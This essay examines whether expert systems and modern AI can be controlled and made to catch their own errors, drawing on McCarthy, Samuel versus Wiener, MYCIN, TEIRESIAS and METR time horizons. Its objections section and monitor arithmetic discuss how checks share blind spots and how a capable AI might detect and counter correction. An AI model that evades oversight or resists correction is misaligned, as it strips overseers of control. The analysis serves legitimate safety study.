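# Whether Knowledge-Based and Intelligent Computer Systems Can Be Controlled and Made to Catch Their Own Errors

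## What the claim says and what control would require

A knowledge-based system is a computer program that applies explicitly stored knowledge to draw conclusions or act. The best-known kind is the expert system, which reproduces a specialist's judgement in a narrow field, such as treating infections, usually with if-then rules. Researchers began building expert systems in the 1960s, and large companies adopted them widely in the 1980s. Most work on artificial intelligence has since moved to neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples. These include language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text and now also carry out tasks.

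Since about 1960, researchers have disagreed over whether people can control knowledge-based and intelligent programs as they become more capable. Some hold that a program acting on stored knowledge is easier to supervise than a simpler machine, because people can ask for its reasons, change what it has stored and build it to check for its own mistakes. Others reply that these programs are too fast, too opaque or too incompletely specified for these methods to work reliably.

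### The argument

McCarthy (1958), one of the founders of the field, gave an early form of the optimistic view in *Programs with Common Sense*. He proposed a program called the advice taker, whose behaviour would be "improvable merely by making statements to it". Programmers normally instruct a machine with a sequence of commands, and to change the sequence they have to know what the machine is doing at each point. People instruct each other mostly by describing the situation and saying what they want. McCarthy pointed out that such descriptions depend much less on their order and on the listener's prior state, which makes it easier to add afterthoughts. This matters for control because a supervisor's corrections are mostly afterthoughts.

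Put as an argument, the claim runs like this:

1. The program's acts depend on stored conditions. It does one thing under one condition and something else under another.
2. People can add conditions, and an added condition can forbid an act, call a person or test the program's own result.
3. A more intelligent program can tell more situations apart, so it can apply finer conditions.
4. More intelligence can therefore mean more control.

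The third step has some merit. A heating timer cannot follow the instruction "stay off while a window is open" because it cannot detect an open window, but a system with a sensor and a rule can. However, as a system becomes more capable, there are also more things it must be forbidden to do. A timer can only switch on or off, while a program that orders drugs or flies an aircraft can do harm in a great many ways, and somebody has to think of the conditions that rule them out.

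The second step is also harder than it looks. In McCarthy's worked example, the advice taker plans a trip to the airport from sixteen premises, including a rule that a person at the car can drive it anywhere within the county. If someone added that the car has no petrol, the program would still conclude that the person can drive, because in ordinary deduction a new premise never removes an old conclusion. For an added statement to forbid anything, the program needs a way to withdraw earlier conclusions.

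### Rules and the program that applies them

Rule-based systems have such a way. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, first published in 1977, divide these systems into a set of rules, a data base and an interpreter. The rules make up most of what engineers call the knowledge base. The data base holds the facts of the current case. The interpreter is a program that repeatedly looks for a rule whose conditions match the data base and carries out that rule's action, which may add or replace facts.

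Take an invented hospital program with three rules:

- **Prescribing rule:** if the patient has a serious bacterial infection, propose drug A.
- **Allergy rule:** if the data base contains a proposed drug and an allergy to that drug, replace the proposal with the note "blocked".
- **Calling rule:** if the data base contains the note "blocked", page the doctor on duty.

A patient arrives with a serious infection and a recorded allergy to drug A. The interpreter in this program uses each rule once per patient. It applies the prescribing rule and writes the proposal into the data base. The allergy rule now matches and removes the proposal, and the calling rule then brings in a person. Whoever wrote the allergy rule did not have to change the prescribing rule or even know its wording because, as Davis and King note, any rule can potentially detect anything that another rule puts in the data base.

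The example also breaks easily. A fourth rule might send every proposed drug to the pharmacy. If the interpreter always takes the first matching rule, and this one is listed above the allergy rule, the order goes out before the allergy check, even though each of the four rules looks sensible on its own. Real systems had this trouble. Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, recalls that the harder faults in MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, came from complex and unexpected interactions between rules, and that a printout of the rules used was of limited value in finding them.

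A program can also check the rules themselves. *Meta-Level Knowledge*, by Davis and Buchanan and also from 1977, describes a program called TEIRESIAS that builds statistical summaries of its existing rules and compares each new rule with them. In one example, an expert enters a rule recommending high-technology investments to clients who pay 50% income tax and follow the market closely. TEIRESIAS reports that most rules mentioning those two facts also mention the client's investment experience, and offers to add a clause about it. This is a clever check on a human author, but it compares new rules only with existing ones, so it can't detect a missing condition that every earlier rule also omits.

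A trained neural network has no list of rules to inspect in this way. It calculates its output from the input using numerical weights, often billions of them, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. Whatever condition makes the network avoid a drug is spread over many of these weights. Preece observes that a record of rules may or may not help a reader, but that the weights of a multi-layer network are unlikely to inform anyone. McCarthy noted in 1958 that such networks are also hard to correct, because a small and interesting change in behaviour has no simple representation in them. Developers can retrain the network or put a separate check around it. With a language model, they can also state the condition in plain English. This closely resembles McCarthy's advice taker, except that no interpreter guarantees that the model will apply the sentence.

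### Four things called control

People who argue about control often mean different things by it. They may mean *predicting* what a system will do, *stopping* it, *explaining* what it did, or *correcting* it so that the same error does not recur. People can have some of these abilities with a given system and lack others.

Foreseeing what a system will do is the most demanding requirement. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for his pessimism about controlling advanced AI, says control is much easier, and theoretically solvable, for deterministic systems, which always respond to the same input in the same way. Determinism helps with testing, since a fault will recur under the same conditions, but in practice it does not give anyone foresight. The programmer of a fully deterministic chess program may still have no idea what move it will make until it makes it.

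Stopping a system requires much less understanding, but the command must arrive in time. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) describe a vehicle on Mars steered from Earth. Its television pictures take between four and twenty minutes to reach Earth, and a command takes as long to return, so an order to stop before a chasm would arrive far too late. They propose putting more intelligence on board. This is the claim in its most practical form, since the vehicle needs its own condition for stopping when no person can supply one in time.

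ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from two international standards bodies, defines control as monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and taking corrective action when they differ. It requires a controllable system to show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Neither condition requires an explanation of how the system works, and ISO/IEC recommends controllability for systems whose techniques cannot provide full explanations or verifiable behaviour.

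European law requires somewhat more. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's provision on human oversight, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. But overriding an output does not correct the system. If a doctor cancels a bad prescription, that patient is protected, but the prescribing rule will propose the same drug for the next one.

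### What a system would have to do to catch its own errors

Self-monitoring takes three steps: detecting that something is wrong, diagnosing the fault, and preventing the harm or its recurrence. In the hospital example, the allergy rule detects a conflict and prevents one bad order, but it doesn't diagnose the fault. The prescribing rule may lack a condition, or the allergy record may belong to another patient, and these faults need different repairs. *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement* (2005) sets the more ambitious goal of a system that detects when it is not behaving as it should and makes targeted changes to its own parts, from recalibrating a sensor to altering its rules of inference. This goal requires all three steps, but a less ambitious design can often skip diagnosis if it has a fallback, a simple action known to be safe, such as slowing down or handing over to a person.

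Under ISO/IEC's definitions, the part that exercises control counts as an external agent, even when engineers build it into the same product, so a system never controls itself. This raises the practical question of how separate the checking part is from the part it checks.

Both parts also need a standard to check against. A *specification* states what a system is supposed to do. A system can fail by breaking its specification, as when a programming slip doubles a dose, or by meeting a specification that is itself wrong, as when the rules prescribe an adult dose for everyone and the program gives it to a child. ISO/IEC accordingly lists "safe or unsafe" separately from "operating or failing to operate as specified". Engineers make a similar distinction between verification, which checks whether they have built the system correctly, and validation, which checks whether it meets the real need.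 A monitor that compares behaviour with the specification can catch the doubled dose but not the child's adult dose, and adding more monitors with the same specification does not change this.

### The arithmetic of checking

The case for layered safety is very strong when the checks are independent, meaning that one check's misses are unrelated to another's. Suppose a system makes 100 errors and a check catches 90% of them, so ten get through. A second, independent check that also catches 90% would catch nine of those ten and leave one. A third such check would leave about one error in every thousand.

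Now suppose that half the errors belong to a kind that neither check can see, a *shared blind spot*, and that each check catches 90% of the rest. If *s* is the share of invisible errors, *c* the catch rate on visible ones and *k* the number of checks, the number remaining out of 100 is

100 × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)^*k*].

With *s* at one half, one check leaves 55 errors, two leave 50.5 and three leave 50.05. Further checks of the same kind would remove almost no more errors, because they cannot catch the 50 invisible ones.

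Engineers can easily miss this in testing. If they measure the checks only on errors they already know how to recognise, both will score 90%. Even measuring each check over all errors doesn't show how many errors the pair will miss. Two checks that each miss ten errors in 100 may miss the same ten or ten different ones, so the pair can leave anywhere from none to ten. The result depends on how often the second check misses an error that the first has missed, which their separate scores do not show.

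Developers now often have language models grade each other's work, and researchers have measured how much the models' errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave the same items to nine models and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. By a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), the nine models are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The formula also implies that even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

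Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so that shared correct answers would not inflate the result. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying design. So as models improve, their remaining errors may increasingly be shared. Checking a model's answers for contradictions helps somewhat, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that this misses shared errors that are internally consistent.

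Checks also create work by flagging correct outputs. If those 100 errors are among 10,000 outputs, and a check wrongly flags only 2% of the correct ones, it raises 198 false alarms in addition to catching 90 errors, and someone has to review all 288 flagged outputs.

### The objections

Seven objections follow from this, and the historical cases test some more thoroughly than others. The first is *speed*, since the system may do its damage before a person can react, as on Mars. The second is *incomplete specification*. Michie and Johnston argue that real situations offer too many possibilities to list beforehand, so some necessary condition will always be missing. The third is *opacity*. They also warn that systems will become impossible to control if they fall outside the "human window", the range in which people can follow a machine's reasoning. The fourth is *shared blind spots*, because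 a monitor may fail exactly where the system fails. The fifth is *inattentive supervisors*. People who watch a mostly reliable machine tend to stop checking it, which Article 14 calls automation bias. The sixth is the *limits of proof*. Formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, doesn't show that the specification is right, and some questions about programs have no general method of solution. The last is *resistance to correction*. *Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls an AI uncontrollable if it can get around or counter nearly all human measures to correct its decisions or restrict its influence. The third step of the argument then counts against its conclusion, since a system able to tell more situations apart might also be able to tell when someone is about to correct it.

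## Samuel's checkers program and the dispute with Wiener

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) better than he could. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a journal article in May 1960, he cited such checkers programs as examples of machines that their makers no longer fully controlled. Samuel replied in the same journal that September.

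### How the program chose a move

Samuel's computer, an IBM 704, could not follow every line of play to the end of the game. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) estimated that this would take 10^21 centuries, even for a machine that considered three moves every billionth of a second. His program looked a few moves ahead and estimated how good each resulting position was. It normally searched at least three moves deep, counting each player's moves separately. It searched further where a capture was pending, and stopped at twenty moves. It usually took about 30 seconds to choose a move.

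To estimate a position, the program measured features of the board, such as which side had more pieces, how many squares each side could move to and who held the centre. It multiplied each feature *f* by a weight *w* and added up the results:

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃ + …

The program couldn't just aim for the position with the highest score, because the opponent would have to cooperate. Suppose it can play A or B. After A, the opponent's replies lead to positions scoring +10 or −5, and after B, to positions scoring +3 or +2. The opponent will presumably pick whatever is worst for the program, so A is worth −5 and B +2, and the program plays B. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

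### How it changed its own weights

Samuel gave the program a list of 38 features in addition to piece advantage, and it used 16 of them at a time. He did not specify how much each feature mattered, or even whether it was good or bad to have. The program worked this out by comparing scores, since a score based on looking ahead is usually better than a score of the position as it stands. After each move, it compared the score it had given the earlier position with the new look-ahead score. If the new score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, and the features that had counted in the program's favour should be given more weight.

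In practice it kept a running record, *C*, of how well each feature had agreed with these changes in score:

*C*(new) = *C*(old) + (*a* − *C*(old)) / *N*

Here *a* is +1 if the feature pointed the same way as the change and −1 if it pointed the other way. *N* started at 16 and grew with use to at most 256, so no single move counted for much, but recent moves always had some effect. At *N* = 16, a feature with a record of 0.20 would rise to 0.25 after one agreement or fall to 0.125 after one disagreement. Features with better records got larger weights. If a record turned negative, the program reversed the feature's sign, and it regularly swapped its weakest features for others on the list.

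The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during a game while Beta kept its own fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha did worse than Beta three times, the program assumed Alpha was on the wrong track and set its largest weight to zero. Over the first 28 games Alpha went from extremely poor play to about the level of a better-than-average player, although the learning was erratic. Samuel reported that 8 or 10 hours of machine time were enough for a program to outplay the person who wrote it. The program had not become a master, and the greatly improved version described in his second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), still could not outplay masters.

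### What Samuel controlled

Samuel prevented the learning procedure from altering one feature, piece advantage, which favoured having more pieces than the opponent. He noted that reversing the feature's sign would make the program play "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces, and that the program would then learn only to give them away more skilfully.

Samuel pointed out that the fixed feature, piece advantage, also kept the program from meeting its training goal without learning anything about checkers. The program adjusted its weights to make its present score match its later one, and it could otherwise have got a perfect match by scoring every position on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. This safeguard is good evidence for the optimistic view of control, since one fixed condition guided everything the program learned. But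 it worked because Samuel understood the task well enough to choose the right condition.

The contest between Alpha and Beta was an early form of self-monitoring, but it probably missed weaknesses that both players shared. Both drew their features from the same list, so a weakness that none of those features described would rarely make either lose to the other. People could find such weaknesses. In his draft epilogue to the project, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel recalled that even players below master level had discovered the limitations of a later version and had led it into lines of play where it did very badly. He called the improvement from his learning method "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of the method's merit.

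Samuel made the most important repairs himself. After the first series of games, he found that opponents' bad moves often misled the program, which attributed the resulting gains to its own evaluation of the board. He therefore made it learn less from unexpected gains. During the second series, a programming error disabled the transfer of weights from Alpha to Beta for part of the tests. The worst result of a fault was a lost game, and Samuel could stop the machine, study the printout and start again.

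### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, worried about machines that people could not stop and study in this way. He rejected the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore always stay open to human interference. His counterexample was checkers programs. Their programmers had supplied the features, but the programs set the detailed weighting of their strategy themselves and went on to beat the programmers with tactics that nobody had foreseen.

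Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But the machine may finish its task long before they understand it, and their criticism would then come too late to prevent anything. He gave the example of a car that hits a wall before the driver can react.

A switch does not solve this problem, because the person holding it must know when to use it. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia. A patient with this condition may have perfectly good muscles and motor nerves but can't stand up, because the body does not report what position it is in. Similarly, someone supervising a fast machine may have full power to stop it and no information that anything is wrong. (Computer scientists have since studied a different difficulty, whether a machine would let people switch it off, in a model called the off-switch game.)

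The machine does not have to be fast in the ordinary sense. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. His argument therefore comes down to a comparison. People can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible.

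A faster machine reduces the right-hand side, and a more complicated one increases the left.

Wiener then warned that people might give a machine the wrong goal. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch weapons in a "push-button war". Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real push-button wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" but fail to preserve the nation. People normally discover that they have stated a goal badly when they see its results, but they can't correct it in time if the machine's action is too fast and irrevocable to interrupt. Wiener concluded that they must therefore be quite sure of the purpose before they start.

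Wiener also made a weaker argument by comparing machines to slaves. He wrote that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. The comparison assumes that an intelligent machine would have aims of its own, as the slaves did, but nothing in the checkers example shows this.

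### Samuel's reply

Samuel attacked that assumption. In *Science* in September 1960, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his reply to Wiener: "Wiener, to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in." He made an exception only for infrequent malfunctions.

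According to Samuel, a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary intentions that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer also specified. His checkers program had both kinds. Samuel gave it the aim of winning. After 42 games of the second series, the program gave its second-largest learned weight to kings on the central squares. This was a subsidiary intention, because the program arrived at it through a procedure that Samuel wrote.

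Samuel added that anyone who disagreed must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Many philosophers accept something close to the second option, so it is less absurd than he thought. Wiener's main argument does not require a machine with a will, since the bottle factory in his example ruins its owner without one.

Samuel held to his position for the next two decades. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981 he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers. Samuel (1981) considered the paper level-headed, but described Wiener's later attitude as "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears "largely unjustified".

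The good record of computers up to 1981 is fairly weak evidence against Wiener, though. He warned about machines that learn and that act too quickly or irrevocably for people to intervene. By Samuel's own account, people had mainly used computers to store and process information, and the automatic factory had not fully arrived.

Samuel also came close to conceding a point in his comments when he quoted Wiener's earlier opinion that the dangers of machines were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and said that this was still valid. A badly chosen rule for winning a war game would be a danger of this kind. On this point the two men disagreed mainly about how much to worry, rather than about what could go wrong.

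### What learning does to Samuel's premise

The claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in is true in the sense that the program and the games it played determined its weights. It is false if it means that the programmer chose the result or knew what it would be. Samuel wrote that the correct signs and weights were unknown when he started, so he cannot have put them in, only a procedure for finding them. Mathematicians can likewise take centuries to find theorems that follow from their axioms.

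Samuel's premise is about where goals come from, while Wiener's argument is about time and foresight, and both can be correct. If Samuel had accidentally reversed the sign of piece advantage, the program would have played to lose its pieces. That goal would have come entirely from him, as he maintained, but it would also have been the opposite of what he wanted, as Wiener warned. Samuel would have noticed within a game or so, whereas people might discover a similar mistake in Wiener's war machine only in a real war.

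Learning also makes it harder to say whose intentions a machine carries out. Opponents who played badly against Samuel's program unintentionally affected its weights, and Samuel had to notice this and compensate for it. As a system learns more of its behaviour from examples, the programmer's intentions explain less of what it does.

Samuel had an advantage over developers of large neural networks because he had a definition for every feature his program used, and the program regularly printed the most important features and their weights. He could see, for instance, that two features had returned to the top of the list with their signs reversed, and he concluded that the learning was unstable.

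### Wiener's timing argument today

Wiener's timing argument now applies to language models that work as agents, using software tools to carry out long, multi-step tasks. METR, which tests AI models, measures the difficulty of the tasks they can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes METR's 50% time horizon as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, OpenAI's August 2025 model. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that model capabilities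 relevant to AI research and development were also getting harder to measure.

Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, but METR estimates that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully. Suppose an agent with a 16-hour horizon works five times faster than a person, and a supervisor can check the work in a quarter of the time a person would need to do it. The agent would finish a 16-hour task in 3.2 hours, and the check would take 4 hours. The supervisor would fall behind a single agent, and ten agents would need about thirteen supervisors. Skipping the checks would be risky because about half the attempts at tasks of this length fail.

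The 16-hour horizon is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different assumptions about human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 7 to 37 hours. The supervisor in the example would fall behind at either extreme, because working time and checking time change together. A longer horizon mainly increases how much work an agent can do before anyone looks at it.

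The danger depends on whether the action is irrevocable, which is the other half of Wiener's condition. If an agent edits a copy of software, a reviewer can take a week and still reject the copy. If it sends payments or deletes the only version of a file, a late review cannot undo the action. The supervisor can make the agent wait for approval before such steps, which makes it much slower, or use an automatic check fast enough to keep up.

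## MYCIN and XCON: rules that can be questioned and edited

Samuel's checkers program stored what it had learned as numerical weights, and he had to work out from a printout what they meant. In 1972 researchers at Stanford University began work on MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics. It stored its knowledge as rules that a doctor could read in English, question and change. At the end of the decade the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation began using the same kind of rules in XCON, a program that worked out how to assemble the company's computers. MYCIN is a good test of how much people can learn by questioning a program's rules, and XCON is a good test of how much work it takes to keep thousands of rules correct.

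### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN covered blood infections and later meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Doctors often have to treat these diseases before the laboratory has identified the organism responsible, so the program had to reason from incomplete evidence. One of its rules, in paraphrase, reads:

Under Rule 37, if the organism is Gram-negative in a standard dye test, is rod-shaped and can live with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae.

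MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected every rule that could identify it and checked each rule's conditions in turn. If it lacked the facts to settle a condition, that condition became a new goal, and the program looked for rules that could settle it or asked the doctor. In a consultation described in *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977), Rule 3 could identify the organism but required its category. Rule 37 could supply the category but depended on where the patient had caught the infection. No rule could settle that, so MYCIN asked the doctor, as question 15.

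The 0.8 in Rule 37 is a *certainty factor*, which measures how strongly the conditions support the conclusion when they are definitely true. If the conditions themselves are doubtful, MYCIN reduces the figure in proportion. When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths *x* and *y*, it combines them as

*x* + *y*(1 − *x*).

Two rules with strengths of 0.7 and 0.4 have a combined strength of 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The second rule removes 40% of the doubt left by the first, and the result is the same whichever rule is applied first.

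The remaining doubt is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the same multiplication that gives the share of errors that two independent safety checks both miss. Both calculations assume independence, so if two rules rest on the same finding, the formula counts it twice. Accidentally entering a rule of strength 0.7 twice would raise the conclusion's certainty to 0.91 without any new evidence.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter on the project's history, recounts that MYCIN's builders first turned to Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and gradually came to reject a purely probabilistic reading of their numbers. According to David Heckerman's *The Certainty Factor Model*, most AI researchers who avoided probability at the time worried about its practical limitations. Certainty factors became the standard method in rule-based systems. Edward Shortliffe,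 who had helped invent them, later wrote *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* with Heckerman. The paper sets out the method's theoretical and practical limits and recommends belief networks, which follow probability theory and explicitly represent which facts depend on which.

### Asking WHY and HOW

A doctor could type WHY instead of answering question 15. MYCIN then printed Rule 37 in English, separating the three conditions it had already established from the one it was asking about. If the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up the chain of rules and explained that it needed the category to identify the organism, using Rule 3. HOW traced the chain in the other direction. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could live with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 27 and gave the certainty factors. When the doctor asked the same about the dye test, it printed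 "You said so" and the number of the question.

MYCIN could do this because it kept a record as it worked. The record was a tree of goals, showing for each one which rules the program had tried, whether they had succeeded and, if not, why they had failed. Its programmers had also built all the rules from a library of only 60 basic components, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate a new rule without anyone writing a description of it. The answers were therefore faithful, in that they described the process that had actually produced the conclusion. (A language model can also explain itself in fluent English, but its explanation may not describe what it did.)

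MYCIN's explanation routines, however, did not read the interpreter's code. Programmers had written their own understanding of the interpreter into each routine, so if someone changed the interpreter without updating the routines, the explanations could have become wrong without any sign of it. Preece also notes that the code that drew up lists of recommended drugs was opaque to users and played no part in the answers to WHY and HOW.

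The questions could still expose a doubtful step. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor said no. MYCIN concluded that the patient's immune system was definitely not suppressed, and therefore that the patient had definitely not received corticosteroids, which suppress it, so it never asked about steroids. If the doctor had forgotten the patient's steroids when answering the general question, the program would have carried the mistake forward with complete certainty. Afterwards, the doctor could ask whether MYCIN had considered steroids and trace the answer back to question 23, but a doctor who had forgotten the steroids would have had little reason to ask.

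### Correcting MYCIN through TEIRESIAS

Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS to let a medical expert repair MYCIN's rules without a programmer. TEIRESIAS could trace a wrong conclusion to its cause and compare new rules with old ones. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) gives a complete session from December 1975, with Davis himself as the expert.

MYCIN had listed two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Davis told TEIRESIAS that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two other organisms were missing. TEIRESIAS started with *Pseudomonas* and displayed Rule 184, which had produced that conclusion. The rule gives weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* when an organism has certain features and its category is unknown. Davis accepted the rule but replied that the category should have been known to be Enterobacteriaceae.

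TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that might have concluded this category and marked the conditions that had stopped them from applying. Davis replied that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied to this patient, so a rule had to be missing. The program asked for a rule that would conclude "Enterobacteriaceae" for this patient. An expert can answer that much more easily than a general request for what he knows about infections.

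Davis typed a rule with two conditions, about the type of infection and the place the sample came from. TEIRESIAS analysed the English word by word and wrongly turned it into four conditions, which he corrected. It then compared the rule with the existing ones, as usual. "I hate to criticize, Dr. Davis," it printed, before suggesting a further condition about how the organism had entered the body. Davis agreed, and the program filled in "GI", for the gastrointestinal tract, from the patient's record. It asked for his reason for the rule and stored this with his name, the date and the case. When it ran the consultation again, all three errors had disappeared, because knowing the category blocked Rule 184 and allowed another rule to find the two missing organisms.

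The session shows correction working well, but under favourable conditions. Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule, so he knew beforehand that one missing rule was the problem. He acknowledged that adding one rule at a time suits the later stages of building a system, when most of its knowledge is in place. An expert also had to notice that the answer was wrong. TEIRESIAS helped most with diagnosis, which is often the slowest part of a repair.

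The new rule might also cause trouble elsewhere. TEIRESIAS took "GI" from this patient to guarantee that the rule would work for that patient, but Davis noted that the right condition might be more general. The rerun tested only the case that had gone wrong. Davis said he had considered "only briefly" the problem of working out how a new rule affects all the other rules.

TEIRESIAS could also list topics on which MYCIN had few rules and prompt the expert to add some. For example, it reported that only two rules could identify an organism as enterococcus. The number of rules was only a rough guide, since some topics need far more than others. Davis saw no easy way to deduce from a knowledge base's contents alone what it lacks.

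### Searching for conflicts and gaps

TEIRESIAS needed a working system and a case that had gone wrong. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, described a program that could examine rules before anyone ran them. They built it for ONCOCIN, which advised doctors at Stanford on chemotherapy. It looked for four kinds of fault:

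- **Conflict:** two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
- **Redundancy:** two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- **Subsumption:** two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other always applies whenever it does.
- **Missing rule:** a situation needs a result and no rule gives one.

The program gathered all the rules that set the same quantity in the same context and drew up a table of every combination of their conditions. In the example from Suwa and colleagues, a system builder had just added one rule and deleted another from the set that determined the dose of the drug Cytoxan. The set used three conditions with two possible values each, which makes eight combinations:

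| Do blood counts allow the full dose? | First cycle of chemotherapy? | First cycle after significant radiation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Rule 80 applies |
| No | Yes | Yes | Rules 67 and 667 give the same dose |
| Yes | Yes | No | Default rule applies |
| No | Yes | No | No rule |
| Yes | No | Yes | Rule 82 applies |
| No | No | Yes | Rules 69 and 600 give different doses |
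| Yes | No | No | Default rule applies |
| No | No | No | No rule |

The conflict could have affected a patient's treatment, because both rules apply when low blood counts call for a reduction, but only Rule 69 reduces the dose. The two gaps also concern patients with low blood counts.

Suwa and colleagues reported that the checker found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, as well as conflicts and redundancies, most of which came from assigning a rule to the wrong context. They did not say how many faults it found or missed. Specialists and programmers also found the tables much easier to interpret than the rules one by one, because a table puts related rules next to each other. The expert had to decide which apparent faults were real, since some combinations make no medical sense and some overlaps are deliberate.

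Such a table doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no condition, so three conditions give eight rows and twenty give more than a million. The checker kept its tables manageable by examining small groups of rules separately and splitting large tables into smaller ones. Its task was also easier because ONCOCIN had no certainty factors. MYCIN did, so several values of the same fact could each be partly supported, and the rows of a table would not necessarily exclude each other. Redundant rules would also do more harm in MYCIN, because the program would count their evidence twice.

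*Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes a later program that also looked for unnecessary conditions and circular chains, in which a rule depends on its own conclusion. Neither program could judge whether the rules were medically right. For instance, if no rule in the Cytoxan set mentioned kidney disease, the table would have no column for it, and the checker could report that the rules were complete and consistent even if they were dangerous for patients with kidney disease.

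### How good MYCIN's advice was

The best evidence on MYCIN's medical performance comes from *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Yu and colleagues added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

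Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own or was a reasonable alternative.

| Source of the prescriptions | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (out of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
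|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (range) | 34–50 (42.5–62.5%) | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest score, but it led the best faculty specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The differences among all ten sources were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but this does not establish that MYCIN was better than the best specialists, and ten cases are too few to settle the question. It is reasonable to conclude that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists did on cases of this kind. It also used drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the hospital's own doctors had never missed a treatable organism, but in eight cases they had prescribed two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or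 none would have been enough.

The specialists disagreed a good deal with each other. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin. The other four added a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable, so an automatic monitor would have had no agreed answer to check MYCIN against. The trial also gave MYCIN clean, human-prepared summaries and did not test whether doctors could use the explanations to catch bad advice.

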